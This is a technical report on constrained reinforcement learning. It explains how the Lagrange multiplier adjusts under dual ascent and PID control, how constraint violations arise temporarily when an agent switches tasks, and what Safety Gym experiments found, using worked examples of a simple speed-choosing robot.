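# Lagrange multiplier dynamics and transient constraint violations when a reinforcement learning agent switches tasks

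## Constrained reinforcement learning and its learned penalty

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts unwanted events such as collisions, and limits how much cost the agent may incur on average. Many algorithms enforce the limit through a penalty weight, the Lagrange multiplier, which they raise while the cost is above the limit and lower while it is below. The right weight depends on the task, so it usually jumps when the task changes, but the algorithm adjusts the learned weight only gradually. Until the learned weight catches up, the agent may exceed a limit it previously met, or act more cautiously than the limit requires.

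### A robot with a collision limit

A wheeled robot might earn reward for reaching a goal in an arena full of obstacles. Each time it reaches the goal, a new one appears somewhere else, until the episode ends after 1,000 time steps. Driving straight at the goal is fastest, but obstacles often lie in the way, and each collision adds 1 to the cost. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trained robots on tasks much like this one from Safety Gym, a suite of simulated benchmarks.

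The robot's policy, π, is the rule that turns sensor readings into probabilities of actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's parameters. Write J(π) for the total reward a policy earns per episode in expectation, and J_C(π) for its expected total cost. (Much of the theory also discounts later rewards and costs a little.) With a limit d of, say, 25 collisions, the robot's problem is:

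maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A decision problem of this form is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

The limit applies to an average, so an episode with 40 collisions does not break it if enough others have 10. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) point out in *Value constrained model-free continuous control* that a constraint satisfied in expectation can still fail at particular moments.

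Designers may prefer a constraint to a fixed penalty for every collision because the right penalty is hard to choose. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) tested fixed penalty weights on six simulated robots under a 25% cap on average motor torque. With a weight of 0.1, the torque of the HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, fell to about 14%, but its reward fell from 2,989.5 without any penalty to slightly below zero. The same weight was too weak for the Swimmer, whose torque stayed at 32.8%. The paper's method, which learns the weight, brought the Swimmer's torque down to 24%. It left the HalfCheetah slightly over the cap at 26.7%, but with a reward of 1,547.

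### The multiplier as a price

Lagrangian methods fold the limit into the objective:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is zero or positive. For a fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so the best policy maximises J − λJ_C. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward at each step is the original reward minus λ times the cost, so any standard algorithm can work on it.

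λ is the price of one collision in units of reward. Suppose a certain shortcut gains the robot 0.4 of reward on average and causes one collision. At λ = 0.3 the shortcut pays. At λ = 0.5 it does not, and a robot that has learned well goes round.

The optimal multiplier, λ*, is the penalty per collision at which the robot's own best choice also solves the constrained problem. Let R(C) be the highest reward any policy can earn with an expected number of collisions C. Given a penalty λ, the agent picks the C that maximises R(C) − λC, which is where the slope of R equals λ. For the agent to stop exactly at the limit d, the penalty must equal the slope there, so λ* = R′(d). This is the extra reward the robot could earn if it were permitted one more collision, which economists call a shadow price. *CLAUSE* (2025) gives the same relation for CMDPs, in a system that searches knowledge graphs under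 several budgets at once. If the robot's fastest route hits only ten obstacles anyway, a limit of 25 doesn't reduce its reward, and λ* is zero.

The argument assumes that R is a smooth curve that flattens as C grows. The flattening is the part that matters, and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves it. The paper describes each policy by the share of (discounted) time it spends in each combination of state and action. Any weighted average of two such descriptions also describes some policy, so the best achievable reward is a concave function of the limit, and searching over penalty weights gives the same optimal value as solving the constrained problem directly. The proof requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that meets the limit with some margin (Slater's condition). For neural networks the result holds approximately,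 with an error that shrinks as the network can represent more policies. Even in theory, several policies can tie at the right penalty weight, and some of them may violate the limit.

λ* is defined exactly in theory but is harder to pin down in training. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained policies at 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on eight tasks, with ten random seeds each, and plotted return against cost. In a task where a robot circles inside a bounded area, return rose steeply up to a cost of about 20 and then barely increased. On a one-legged hopper, the curve flattened and then steepened again above a cost of about 300. An ideal R cannot do this, so the trained policies had presumably not reached the ideal. Even with the best fixed multiplier for each of two cost limits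 per task, the average cost exceeded the limit in seven of the sixteen settings.

### How the price adjusts

Since nobody knows λ* in advance, the algorithm searches for it. After each batch of experience it measures the cost and applies dual ascent:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The step size η sets how much λ changes for a given gap between the average number of collisions and the limit. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of an open-source library, gives example settings with a limit of 25, a starting λ of 0.001 and an η of 0.035. If the robot averages 50 collisions, the plain rule adds 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.875 to λ. Software often passes this step through an adaptive optimiser, which changes its size. The cut-off at zero prevents λ from becoming negative, which would reward the robot for colliding.

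Apart from the cut-off, λ is a running total of past excess and slack, so it rises only after the agent has gone over the limit. It can also rise faster than it can fall. Cost cannot go below zero, so slack never exceeds d and λ drops by at most ηd per update, while a very unsafe policy can push it up much faster. With a limit of 1 instead of 25, a λ that is too high falls by at most 0.035 per update.

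Bohez and colleagues warn that the multiplier λ can grow very large while a constraint stays unmet, and that the resulting swings in the objective can destabilise learning. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the whole objective by 1 + λ. Reward then has weight 1/(1 + λ) and cost has weight λ/(1 + λ), so at λ = 9 nine tenths of the weight falls on avoiding cost and the agent learns about reward very slowly.

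### Why the multiplier moves slowly

The update rule for λ is a correct gradient step only if J_C is computed for the policy that is optimal at the current λ. With a half-trained policy, J_C can be misleading, since the robot may be colliding because it has not yet adapted to λ rather than because λ is too low. Paternain and colleagues handle this by training the policy almost to completion before each change of λ. That takes a lot of training, so most algorithms update both together but change λ more slowly. In the proof by Tessler and colleagues, the ratio of λ's step size to the policy's must shrink towards zero, and the critic, a learned estimate of future reward, updates fastest of all. λ then stays almost constant while the policy adapts to it, so each update of λ uses a policy that is almost fully trained for the current value.

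This separation of time scales is common but not necessary. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) presents methods that run both updates on one time scale, with an added regularising term, and proofs that the policies themselves converge, whereas many other guarantees cover only an average over past policies.

None of this keeps the robot safe on the way. Stooke and colleagues draw the consequence directly: if λ must move more slowly than the policy, many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. The update also tends to overshoot and oscillate. Paternain and colleagues do bound the number of multiplier updates that their method needs to come within a tolerance ε of the optimum:

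K ≤ (λ₀ − λ*)² / (2ηε)

This formula is for a single constraint, and λ₀ is the starting value. The bound is proportional to the square of the distance between λ₀ and λ*, so starting 0.5 away instead of 2 away makes it 16 times smaller. A larger η also lowers the bound, but it widens the region around the optimum in which the method settles. The formula limits how long the search takes, but it does not limit the number of collisions.

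Guarantees about long-run averages offer even less protection against transient violations. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves that an agent meets its requirements on average over unlimited time if it keeps updating λ and always acts on the best policy for the current λ. Suppose the robot exceeds its collision limit by 20 in each of 50 updates. Averaged over 100,000 updates, those 1,000 extra collisions are an excess of only 0.01 per update, and this average keeps shrinking, so the theorem still holds even though the collisions have damaged the robot.

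### What changes when the task changes

If the collision rule stays the same but the reward for each goal increases tenfold, the shortcut that gained 0.4 now gains 4, and a penalty of 0.5 no longer deters the robot. Stooke and colleagues show that multiplying all rewards by ρ leaves the optimal policy unchanged but multiplies λ* by ρ. A robot that already behaves optimally will therefore start to learn worse behaviour after the tenfold increase, because its λ is now ten times too low. In their experiments with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10, the training curves differed dramatically, and at the factor of 10, λ had still not reached its full value when training ended. Rebalancing the reward and cost gradients to equal size made the curves nearly identical. This corrects for a change in the scale of R, but it cannot be expected to correct for a change in its shape, as when the new goals are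 behind the obstacles and avoiding each collision requires a long detour.

A change of reward is also the hardest kind of change for dual ascent to detect. At the moment of the switch, the robot still drives and collides as before, so neither J_C − d nor the update to λ changes. Violations begin only as the policy learns to pursue the new reward, and λ responds after that.

A change of dynamics, such as a worn wheel or a slippery floor, can show up at once because the same policy now produces more collisions. It also changes λ*. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that the right coefficients depend on the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know. Changing the cost to include brushing against a curtain raises J_C even though the robot moves exactly as before. Some cost changes only change the unit. For example, counting every collision twice and doubling the limit halves λ* but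 leaves the problem unchanged.

When the limit changes, the designer knows beforehand how much the measured error will jump. Tightening d from 25 to 10 raises it by exactly 15, and the new λ* is the slope of the same curve at a different point. Loosening the limit causes no violation, but it leaves the robot too careful for a while. New goal positions within an episode are not a task switch, because J and J_C already average over them.

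### What carries over

When the task switches, the designer can separately keep or discard several components, including the policy and the critics. Stooke and colleagues use separate critics for reward and cost because λ may change quickly. Tessler and colleagues train a single critic on reward minus λ times cost, so after an abrupt change in λ its estimates still reflect the old λ. If only the reward changes, a separate cost critic remains accurate for the current policy, but if the dynamics change, both the reward and cost critics can be wrong.

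Resetting the multiplier returns it to its default, carrying it over keeps its last value, and a warm start gives it a value chosen for the new task. Defaults vary, with SafePO's example starting at 0.001, Spoor and colleagues at 1, and Stooke and colleagues at 0. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for OmniSafe, another open-source library, a large initial value risks low reward and a small one risks violations. A reset to nearly zero removes almost all of the penalty while the policy is still adapting.

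The last item is the controller's memory. In plain dual ascent, this consists of λ and any averages its optimiser keeps. A PID controller, which also reacts to the current error and its trend, stores the accumulated error and the previous cost, and the version in OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier* adds smoothing and a delay. A PID controller recomputes λ from these stored values at every update. Setting λ to zero without clearing the accumulated error therefore has almost no effect, because the next update restores most of λ's previous value.

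## A task switch worked out by hand

A small example, invented for this report, shows how a task switch produces constraint violations and how the starting value of λ changes them.

A delivery robot chooses only its speed, x ≥ 0. The reward is ax − x²/2, which rises with speed until x = a, and a is larger when the task is more urgent. Collisions rise in proportion to speed, so in suitable units the expected cost is x. The limit on this cost is d = 1.

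Under a penalty λ, the robot maximises ax − x²/2 − λx. The slope of this expression is a − x − λ, so the best speed is:

x(λ) = max(0, a − λ)

This equals the limit when λ = λ* = a − 1. Task A has a = 2 and λ* = 1. Task B is more urgent, with a = 5 and λ* = 4. The correct speed is 1 in both tasks, but the penalty needed to keep the robot at that speed differs.

### A policy that adapts at once

Suppose first that the robot finds the best speed for the current λ before every update of λ, and that η = 0.1. The robot has settled in task A, with λ = 1, when task B begins. Under carry-over, λ is still 1, so the speed jumps to 4 and the violation is 3. The update adds 0.3 to λ, which lowers the speed to 3.7 and the violation to 2.7. Each violation is 0.9 times the one before, so the violations add up to 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. The violation takes 33 iterations to fall below 0.1.

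| Switch | Start of the new task | First violation | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Carry-over, λ = 1 | 3 | 30 |
| A to B | Reset, λ = 0 | 4 | 40 |
| A to B | Warm start, λ = 3.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| B to A | Carry-over, λ = 4 | none | 0 |
| B to A | Reset, λ = 0 | 1 | 10 |

When the agent switches from A to B, resetting λ is worse than carrying it over, because the reset moves λ further from the right value, 4. The warm start misses that value by an eighth but still avoids five sixths of the violation that occurs under carry-over.

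When the robot switches from B to A, carrying over λ causes no violations but loses reward. At λ = 4, the penalty for moving exceeds any reward the robot can earn by moving, so it stands still. The slack is then 1, so λ falls by only 0.1 per iteration. The robot stands still for 21 iterations, and in each it forgoes the reward of 1.5 it could have earned at the limit. Resetting λ gets the robot moving immediately but causes a total violation of 10.

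### Adding up the violations

All of these totals follow from the update rule. While the cut-off at zero is inactive, each update changes λ by η times the current violation:

λₖ₊₁ − λₖ = η(J_C,ₖ − d)

Adding up these equations over K iterations cancels every intermediate value of λ on the left and leaves λ_K − λ₀. Dividing by η gives:

net violation = (final λ − starting λ) / η

From A to B under carry-over, the net total violation is (4 − 1)/0.1 = 30. The derivation doesn't depend on how the policy learns. If λ ends at the new λ*, a better policy optimiser can change when the violations occur but not their net total, which depends only on the step size and how far λ has to move.

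Control engineers use the same result. *Controller Design*, a textbook chapter on PID control, considers a constant disturbance that the controller can cancel only by raising its output by 1. The error summed over time then equals 1 divided by the integral gain, which corresponds to η here. The proportional and derivative terms don't affect this total because both are zero once the system is at rest.

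With η = 1, the robot in this example would reach λ = 4 in a single update, after a total violation of 3. Such a large η works here only because the policy adapts instantly.

The net total can also hide violations. If the robot goes from A to B and back to A under carry-over, it exceeds the limit by a total of 30 and then stays below it by a total of 30, so the net violation is zero even though the extra collisions happened. With a reset at each switch, the round trip produces a positive violation of 50. According to the same chapter, net error is a suitable measure when a product flows into a mixing tank, where an excess and a shortfall blend together. *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* (2021) criticizes net measures because they let slack cancel earlier excess, and it bounds a stricter measure that doesn't.

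### How an easy task erases the multiplier

The robot now switches from task B to an undemanding task with a = 0.5. Even without a penalty it would choose a speed of 0.5, so the limit does not bind and λ* = 0. It starts the new task with λ = 4 and stands still for 36 iterations while λ falls to 0.4. λ reaches zero six iterations later.

If task B then returns, the robot starts with no penalty. The first violation is 4 and the total is 40, the same as after a deliberate reset and worse than if the robot had come from task A. After a shorter stay of 20 iterations in the easy task, λ would be 2 and the return to B would produce a total of 20. While the robot stands still in the easy task, each iteration adds 1 to the total violation after B returns.

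Once λ reaches zero, the identity becomes an inequality. The cut-off can only make the new λ larger than the plain sum, so the net violation is at most (final λ − starting λ)/η. *Online Convex Optimization with Time-Varying Constraints* (2017) uses this step to bound the average violation in terms of the final value of a "virtual queue", an accumulator with the same cut-off, and how far the decisions move. Slack that accrues after λ has reached zero does not change λ, so the robot could spend a thousand iterations in the easy task and its later violation in B would still be 40, although the net total over the whole period would be far below zero.

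*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) describes dual restarts, which set λ to zero as soon as the constraint has slack. In the switch from B to A, this would cut the robot's idle iterations from 21 to 1, but it would cause the same violation of 10 as any other reset. The technique also requires knowing exactly whether the constraint has slack. In task B, a single batch that happened to have slightly fewer collisions than the limit would take λ from 4 to 0 and cause a total violation of 40 without any change of task.

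### A policy that lags too

Real policies need time to respond to a new penalty. Let the speed move towards its best value at a rate κ, and treat time as continuous:

dx/dt = κ(a − λ − x)

dλ/dt = η(x − d)

The first equation is gradient ascent on the penalised reward, and the second is dual ascent. Write v = x − d for the violation. Since a − d = λ*, the first equation becomes dv/dt = κ(λ* − λ − v). Differentiating it once more and replacing dλ/dt by ηv gives:

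v″ + κv′ + κηv = 0

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The friction is κ and the stiffness of the spring is κη. Whether the weight swings depends on the damping ratio:

ζ = κ / (2√(κη)) = ½√(κ/η)

When the damping ratio is below 1, the violation oscillates around zero as it shrinks. At 1 (critical damping), it returns to zero as quickly as it can without oscillating, and above 1 it returns more slowly. If the multiplier moves much more slowly than the policy, as many convergence proofs require, the system is heavily damped.

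This analysis goes back to *Constrained Differential Optimization* (1988), in which Platt and Barr wanted neural networks to satisfy exact constraints. They combined descent on the network's state with ascent on the multiplier and obtained the general version of the spring equation, with a matrix in place of the single friction term. This damping matrix is the curvature of the objective plus λ times the curvature of the constraint. Their convergence proof assigns the system kinetic energy from its motion and potential energy from the constraint violation. If the state stays bounded and the damping matrix is positive definite, meaning that it resists motion in every direction, the total energy falls until the system comes to rest with the constraint satisfied.

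In the robot example, the damping comes from the term −x²/2, which makes each further increase in speed add less reward. If the reward were just ax, there would be no damping and the speed would oscillate around the limit forever. Platt and Barr saw such oscillations when they used the basic method to reconstruct codewords from noisy signals, a task with a linear objective. They removed the oscillations by adding a quadratic penalty on violations, and penalty strengths from 0.02 to 2.0 worked.

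Now let the robot switch from A to B under carry-over, with κ = 0.1 and η = 0.4. The damping ratio is 0.25. At the moment of the switch the speed is still 1, so v = 0, but v′ = κ(4 − 1) = 0.3. The solution is approximately:

v(t) = 1.55 e^(−0.05t) sin(0.194t)

The violation peaks at about 1.07 after 7 time units. The speed returns to the limit after 16, but by then λ has reached 5.3, well above the required 4. The robot therefore slows below the limit and stays there until about t = 32, when a second violation begins, peaking at 0.21. The positive violations add up to about 13.5 and the slack to 6.0. The net total is 7.5, which equals (4 − 1)/0.4, in agreement with the identity.

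In *Analog Circuits for Constrained Optimization*, Platt observed similar behaviour in hardware. One voltage in his circuits served as the multiplier, and an external square wave changed the constraint abruptly. When he strengthened the constraint forces without adding damping, the circuit overshot and oscillated before settling. In another circuit, built around a two-state switch, the best solution jumped at certain moments. The circuit then briefly violated the constraint before gradually restoring it, a transient violation in the sense used here.

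Oscillation can cause violations even after a switch to a task that needs a smaller penalty. In the switch from B to A with λ carried over, the robot that adapts instantly never exceeds the limit. The lagging robot slows to a halt while λ falls to zero, below the 1 that task A needs. It then speeds up and exceeds the limit by as much as 0.36, for a positive total of 4.5.

Starting with the correct λ doesn't guarantee safety either. Stooke and colleagues point out that λ may move away from λ* even if it happens to start there, because each iteration only partly optimises the policy. Suppose task B begins with λ at exactly 4, but the robot is driving at speed 2. λ climbs to 5.4 before returning to 4, and the positive violations total 6.4. The net violation is zero by the identity, since λ starts and ends at the same value.

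### Adding a proportional term

Dual ascent reacts only to the accumulated violation. Proportional control adds a term for the present one:

λ = I + K_P(x − d), with dI/dt = η(x − d)

Here I is the accumulated part, which plain dual ascent uses alone, and K_P is the proportional gain. The rate of change of λ is now ηv + K_P v′, and the spring equation becomes:

v″ + κ(1 + K_P)v′ + κηv = 0

The stiffness is the same as before, and the friction is 1 + K_P times as large. Stooke and colleagues derived the general form of this result. With K_P = 3, the damping ratio rises from 0.25 to 1. After the switch from A to B, v(t) = 0.3t e^(−0.2t), which peaks at about 0.55 and never drops below zero, so the positive and net totals are both 7.5.

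The system is critically damped when K_P = 2√(η/κ) − 1. Sohrabi and colleagues give the equivalent formula for one variable and one constraint. They also show that the momentum methods common in machine learning, which keep part of the previous step, amount to PI (proportional plus integral) control with a smoothed error and a negative proportional gain. Ordinary positive momentum on λ therefore tends to worsen the oscillation.

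The next table gives the switch from A to B under carry-over for several settings, all with κ = 0.1.

| η | K_P | Peak violation | Positive total | Net total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0 | 2.21 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.64 | 35.8 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.07 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 0.63 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.55 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 0.10 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Dual ascent can reach critical damping without a proportional term, but only if η is reduced to 0.025. This removes the swings but raises the total violation to 120, sixteen times the total with the proportional controller.

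Raising η instead brings diminishing returns. Going from 0.4 to 1.6 divides the net total by four, but the positive total falls only from 13.5 to 5.7, because slack now offsets a larger share of the excess. The swings become twice as frequent and die out no faster, since their size shrinks at the rate κ/2 regardless of η.

Åström and Hägglund (2020), in *PID Control*, give an industrial example in which the better controller depends on which of the two measures is used. For a process of three identical lags in series, they compare a controller tuned for low net error with one tuned for low absolute error, which counts excess and shortfall alike. The first has about twice the integral gain and so about half the net error (0.15 against 0.30), but its response oscillates, so its absolute error is higher (0.74 against 0.53).

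A very large proportional gain lowers the peak but slows the recovery. At K_P = 30 the peak is only 0.10, but the excess then takes more than 50 time units to halve, and the total is still 7.5. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves the general version of this trade-off. It shows that PI updates of the multiplier are closely related to the older augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a quadratic penalty on violations much like the one Platt and Barr used. The two methods produce identical sequences of solutions for equality constraints, given matching settings and starting points, and share the same stable solutions for inequality constraints. In both, a larger proportional gain damps oscillation but eventually makes the problem ill-conditioned, with some parts of the system moving far more slowly than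 others.

Proportional control removes the oscillation and the extra violation of about 6 that it causes in this example. For a given change in λ*, only the integral gain η or the starting value can alter the net total of 7.5. With a proportional term, the relevant starting value is that of I.

Adjusting the starting λ also gives more precise control. If the robot begins at the limit and no cut-off applies, the whole response is proportional to the distance between the starting λ and λ*. Resetting λ to zero increases this distance from 3 to 4, so the peak and both totals grow by a third. A warm start at 3.5 reduces the distance to 0.5, which makes the peak and totals one sixth of their original values. Combined with K_P = 3, the warm start leaves a peak of 0.09 and a total of 1.25.

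### Where deep reinforcement learning departs from the example

The summation identity depends only on the update rule, so it also holds when a neural network controls a real robot. It requires plain dual ascent, because an adaptive optimiser breaks the exact relation between λ and the accumulated violation. The identity uses measured costs, which in reinforcement learning are averages over a limited number of episodes and differ from the true expected cost.

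This measurement noise matters more for the proportional term, which passes every random jump in cost directly to λ. When Sohrabi and colleagues trained a classifier under fairness constraints, PI control without smoothing made the multipliers noisy and the training unstable. With heavy smoothing of the proportional term, PI control reduced the violation faster than dual ascent and reached a training accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 89% for dual ascent.

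Their method leaves the integral term unsmoothed, and the robot example suggests a good reason for this. If plain dual ascent with κ = 0.1 and η = 0.4 used a running average of the cost instead of its current value, the oscillations would grow instead of fading when the average's time constant exceeded about 3.3 time units. Critics in deep reinforcement learning also add delay, because they take time to learn how a changed policy performs.

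The example also assumes that the policy always adapts at the same rate. A neural network may respond quickly to one change in penalty and slowly to another, so no single K_P gives critical damping throughout training. Dividing the objective by 1 + λ, a standard safeguard used by Stooke and colleagues, can also change the rate. Under plain gradient ascent, it would cut κ from 0.1 to 0.02 at λ = 4 and lower the damping ratio from 0.25 to 0.11.

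The most convenient assumption is that the reward is smooth and concave. With a neural network, the penalised objective can be non-concave near a good solution, and plain dual ascent may then fail to converge to it. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that PI control with a large enough proportional gain makes all such solutions stable, under standard regularity conditions and with small enough step sizes. Their proof covers one gradient step on the policy per update of λ. Many reinforcement learning algorithms take several, and the equivalence with the augmented Lagrangian fails from the second step onwards.

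Finally, the robot can always meet its limit by slowing down. After a real switch this may be impossible, for instance if damage makes some collisions unavoidable. Platt and Barr noted that when constraints contradict each other, the multipliers grow without bound, and suggested capping them at a large value.

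## PID control of the multiplier in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues introduced the proportional term from the worked example to constrained reinforcement learning, and tested it together with a derivative term on simulated robots. As far as they knew, nobody had used either term for a learned multiplier before.

### Dual ascent as integral control

The work started from a training run in which a four-legged robot pressed buttons under a cost limit of 200. Although the task never changed, the cost and λ oscillated throughout training under dual ascent, with λ lagging the cost by a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees.

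The lag follows from the update rule, which raises λ for as long as the cost is above the limit, so λ peaks only when the cost has come back down to the limit. If the violation is A sin(ωt), integrating it at rate η gives −(ηA/ω) cos(ωt) plus a constant, a wave that lags the violation by a quarter of a cycle. The penalty is therefore weakest as the cost rises through the limit and strongest as it falls back through. Control engineers associate this pattern with a badly tuned integral controller, whose output is a running total of past errors.

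Stooke and colleagues then described the whole of training as a system under feedback control:

θₖ₊₁ = F(θₖ, λₖ)

yₖ = J_C(θₖ)

λₖ = h(y₀, …, yₖ, d)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, F for the policy update and y for the measured cost. Nobody can write F down in a useful form, but the designer can choose h, and dual ascent is only one option. The paper adds that the upward pressure on cost changes as the agent gets better at earning reward. The controller therefore has to respond to changing conditions even within a single task.

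### The update, line by line

The replacement for dual ascent has five lines, which run once per training iteration:

1. Δ = J_C − d
2. ∂ = max(0, J_C − J_C,prev)
3. I ← max(0, I + Δ)
4. λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)
5. J_C,prev ← J_C

The accumulated error I and the previous cost J_C,prev both start at zero. The first line computes the current violation. The second computes how much the cost has risen since the last iteration and returns zero if it has fallen, so the derivative term resists increases without slowing decreases. The derivative term also acts while the cost is still below the limit, when dual ascent would be lowering λ.

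The third line accumulates violations with the same cut-off at zero as dual ascent, and the gain K_I in the fourth line corresponds to the step size η. When K_P and K_D are zero, the rule reduces to dual ascent. The integral term is necessary because once the cost has settled at the limit, Δ and ∂ are both zero, and only the integral I keeps λ at the level the task requires.

λ has its own cut-off, which doesn't affect I. When the cost is far below the limit, K_P Δ is a large negative number and can bring λ to zero while I keeps most of its value.

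*Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) gives details that these lines omit. Because cost measurements are noisy, the code uses a moving average of Δ for the proportional term and a moving average of the cost for the derivative term. In the experiments, these averages kept 95% and 90% of their old values at each iteration, and the derivative term compared the current cost with the cost 15 iterations earlier. Achiam also shows that adding a quadratic penalty to the standard method gives exactly the PI rule. Only the derivative term therefore goes beyond that penalty, although the 2020 paper had presented PI control as an improvement on it.

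λ then enters the policy update through the weight u = λ/(1 + λ):

∇L = (1 − u)∇J − u∇J_C

This is the division by 1 + λ from the first section, which Stooke and colleagues also applied to their dual ascent baseline. As a side effect, the policy update becomes less sensitive to λ as λ grows. Raising λ from 0 to 1 increases u by 0.5, while raising it from 9 to 10 increases u by less than 0.01. A controller that set u directly would avoid this, and they suggested one but did not try it. The two gradients come from the separate critics described earlier, which matter more here because the proportional and derivative terms make λ jump more often.

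### Robots, limits and measurements

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, which has three robots of increasing difficulty. Point slides and turns on a plane, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs and twelve joints. Each time step with an unsafe interaction incurs a cost of 1. Stooke and colleagues used four of the Safety Gym tasks.

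| Task | What the robot must do | What it must avoid | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Reach a series of goals | Hazard zones | 25 |
| CarButton1 | Press the highlighted button | Hazard zones, moving objects, wrong buttons | 50 |
| DoggoGoal2 | Reach a series of goals | More hazard zones, fragile vases | 50 |
| DoggoButton1 | Press the highlighted button | Hazard zones, moving objects, wrong buttons | 200 |

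The DoggoButton1 experiments also used limits of 50, 100 and 150. The policies were trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that restricts how much each batch of experience can change the policy. The gains were chosen by hand, with five values of K_I from 10⁻⁴ to 1 and K_P values of 0, 0.25 and 1. Results in the main comparison are averages of four runs per setting. Each iteration collected 128 time steps from each of 104 parallel copies of the task, for a total of 13,312 steps, or about 13 episodes.

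Their safety measure adds up the excess over all iterations and ignores slack:

C_FOM = Σ max(0, J_C,k − d)

C_FOM is the positive violation used in the earlier sections. Ray and colleagues had instead recommended the cost rate, which is the average cost per time step over the whole of training. They argued that equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk, whether or not they exceed the limit. But they conceded that an oscillating run and a steady one can have the same cost rate. With a limit of 25, for example, a run that alternates between costs of 0 and 50 has the same cost rate as a run that stays at 25, even though the first run exceeds the limit in every second iteration. C_FOM is the better measure for transient violations, but noise adds to it, because a policy whose cost is exactly at the limit will measure slightly above it in about half of its batches.

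### What the proportional term changed

Stooke and colleagues found that dual ascent produced oscillation, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in most Safety Gym tasks. On DoggoButton1 with K_I = 10⁻², adding K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at all four limits while the robot still earned good rewards.

Across the full range of gains on DoggoGoal2, raising K_I under dual ascent alone made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared. The spring equation from the worked example predicts smaller and faster swings but not their disappearance, so at high gains they may have become too small to see in the noise. The largest values of K_I also reduced the reward. With a proportional term, most oscillations shrank to the level of the noise for K_I above 10⁻⁴, and rewards stayed fairly high for K_I below 10⁻¹. Some of these settings gave a combination of high reward and low C_FOM that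 no value of K_I achieved under dual ascent.

On all four tasks, the proportional term lowered C_FOM for every K_I below 10⁻¹. A designer who doesn't know the right K_I therefore risks less by including the proportional term.

Stooke and colleagues also reported a new state of the art compared with the original benchmark, but the two studies differ in more than the controller. Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 for every task and used smaller networks without memory. Their Doggo robots earned almost no reward with Lagrangian methods. Stooke and colleagues gave Doggo limits of 50 to 200 and a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next. Comparing values of K_P within the later study gives better evidence of the controller's effect, since the rest of the set-up was the same.

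OmniSafe's *Case Study*, later work by another team, found a similar benefit. It compares PPO under dual ascent with PPO under a PID controller on four tasks, with five random seeds and 10 million steps per run, and reports that the PID version markedly reduced the largest violations. However, the comparison excludes data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, so it may omit some of the worst episodes.

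### Why a very large integral gain cost reward

By the identity from the worked example, the net violation after a switch is inversely proportional to K_I, so raising K_I should reduce it. But raising K_I also reduced the reward. To find out why, Stooke and colleagues compared three controllers on DoggoButton1 over 40 million steps: dual ascent with K_I = 10⁻³, dual ascent with K_I = 10⁻¹, and PI control with K_I = 10⁻³.

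The high-gain version kept the cost close to the limit, but its u jumped repeatedly between 0 and 1 over the first 500 iterations. The policy update depends almost entirely on cost when u is near 1 and on reward when u is near 0, so the agent kept switching between the two objectives. It ended with a lower reward than under PI control, where u was fairly steady and every update could improve the reward.

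Noise probably explains much of the jumping. Each cost estimate comes from about 13 episodes, so it varies from batch to batch even if the policy doesn't change. At K_I = 10⁻¹, a batch with a cost estimate 20 above the limit adds 2 to λ and can raise u from 0 to 0.67 in one update. At K_I = 10⁻³, the same batch adds 0.02. The proportional term avoids much of this problem because it acts on a smoothed violation and doesn't accumulate.

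### Derivative control and a raised limit

On DoggoButton1 with a cost limit of 200 and K_I = 1, the cost overshot the limit under both dual ascent and PI control with K_P = 2. Derivative gains between 2 and 5 removed the overshoot in both cases. They also made the cost rise more slowly before it reached the limit, which gives a human supervisor more time to intervene.

In further runs, Stooke and colleagues raised the limit after 5 million training steps, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. They used K_I = 1, no proportional term and a K_D of 0, 1 or 5. These changes count as task switches in this report, but of the mildest kind, because a policy that met the old limit also meets the new one.

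Without derivative control, the cost still overshot the new limit. On PointGoal1, the error dropped by 25 when the limit changed, which at such a high gain must have driven λ to zero almost immediately. The agent then learned without a penalty until its cost passed 35, when λ could start to grow again. The lagging delivery robot exceeded its limit for the same reason when it moved from an urgent task to a less urgent one. Derivative control made the cost rise more gradually and reduced the overshoot, because the rising cost kept λ above zero.

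### Rewards on different scales

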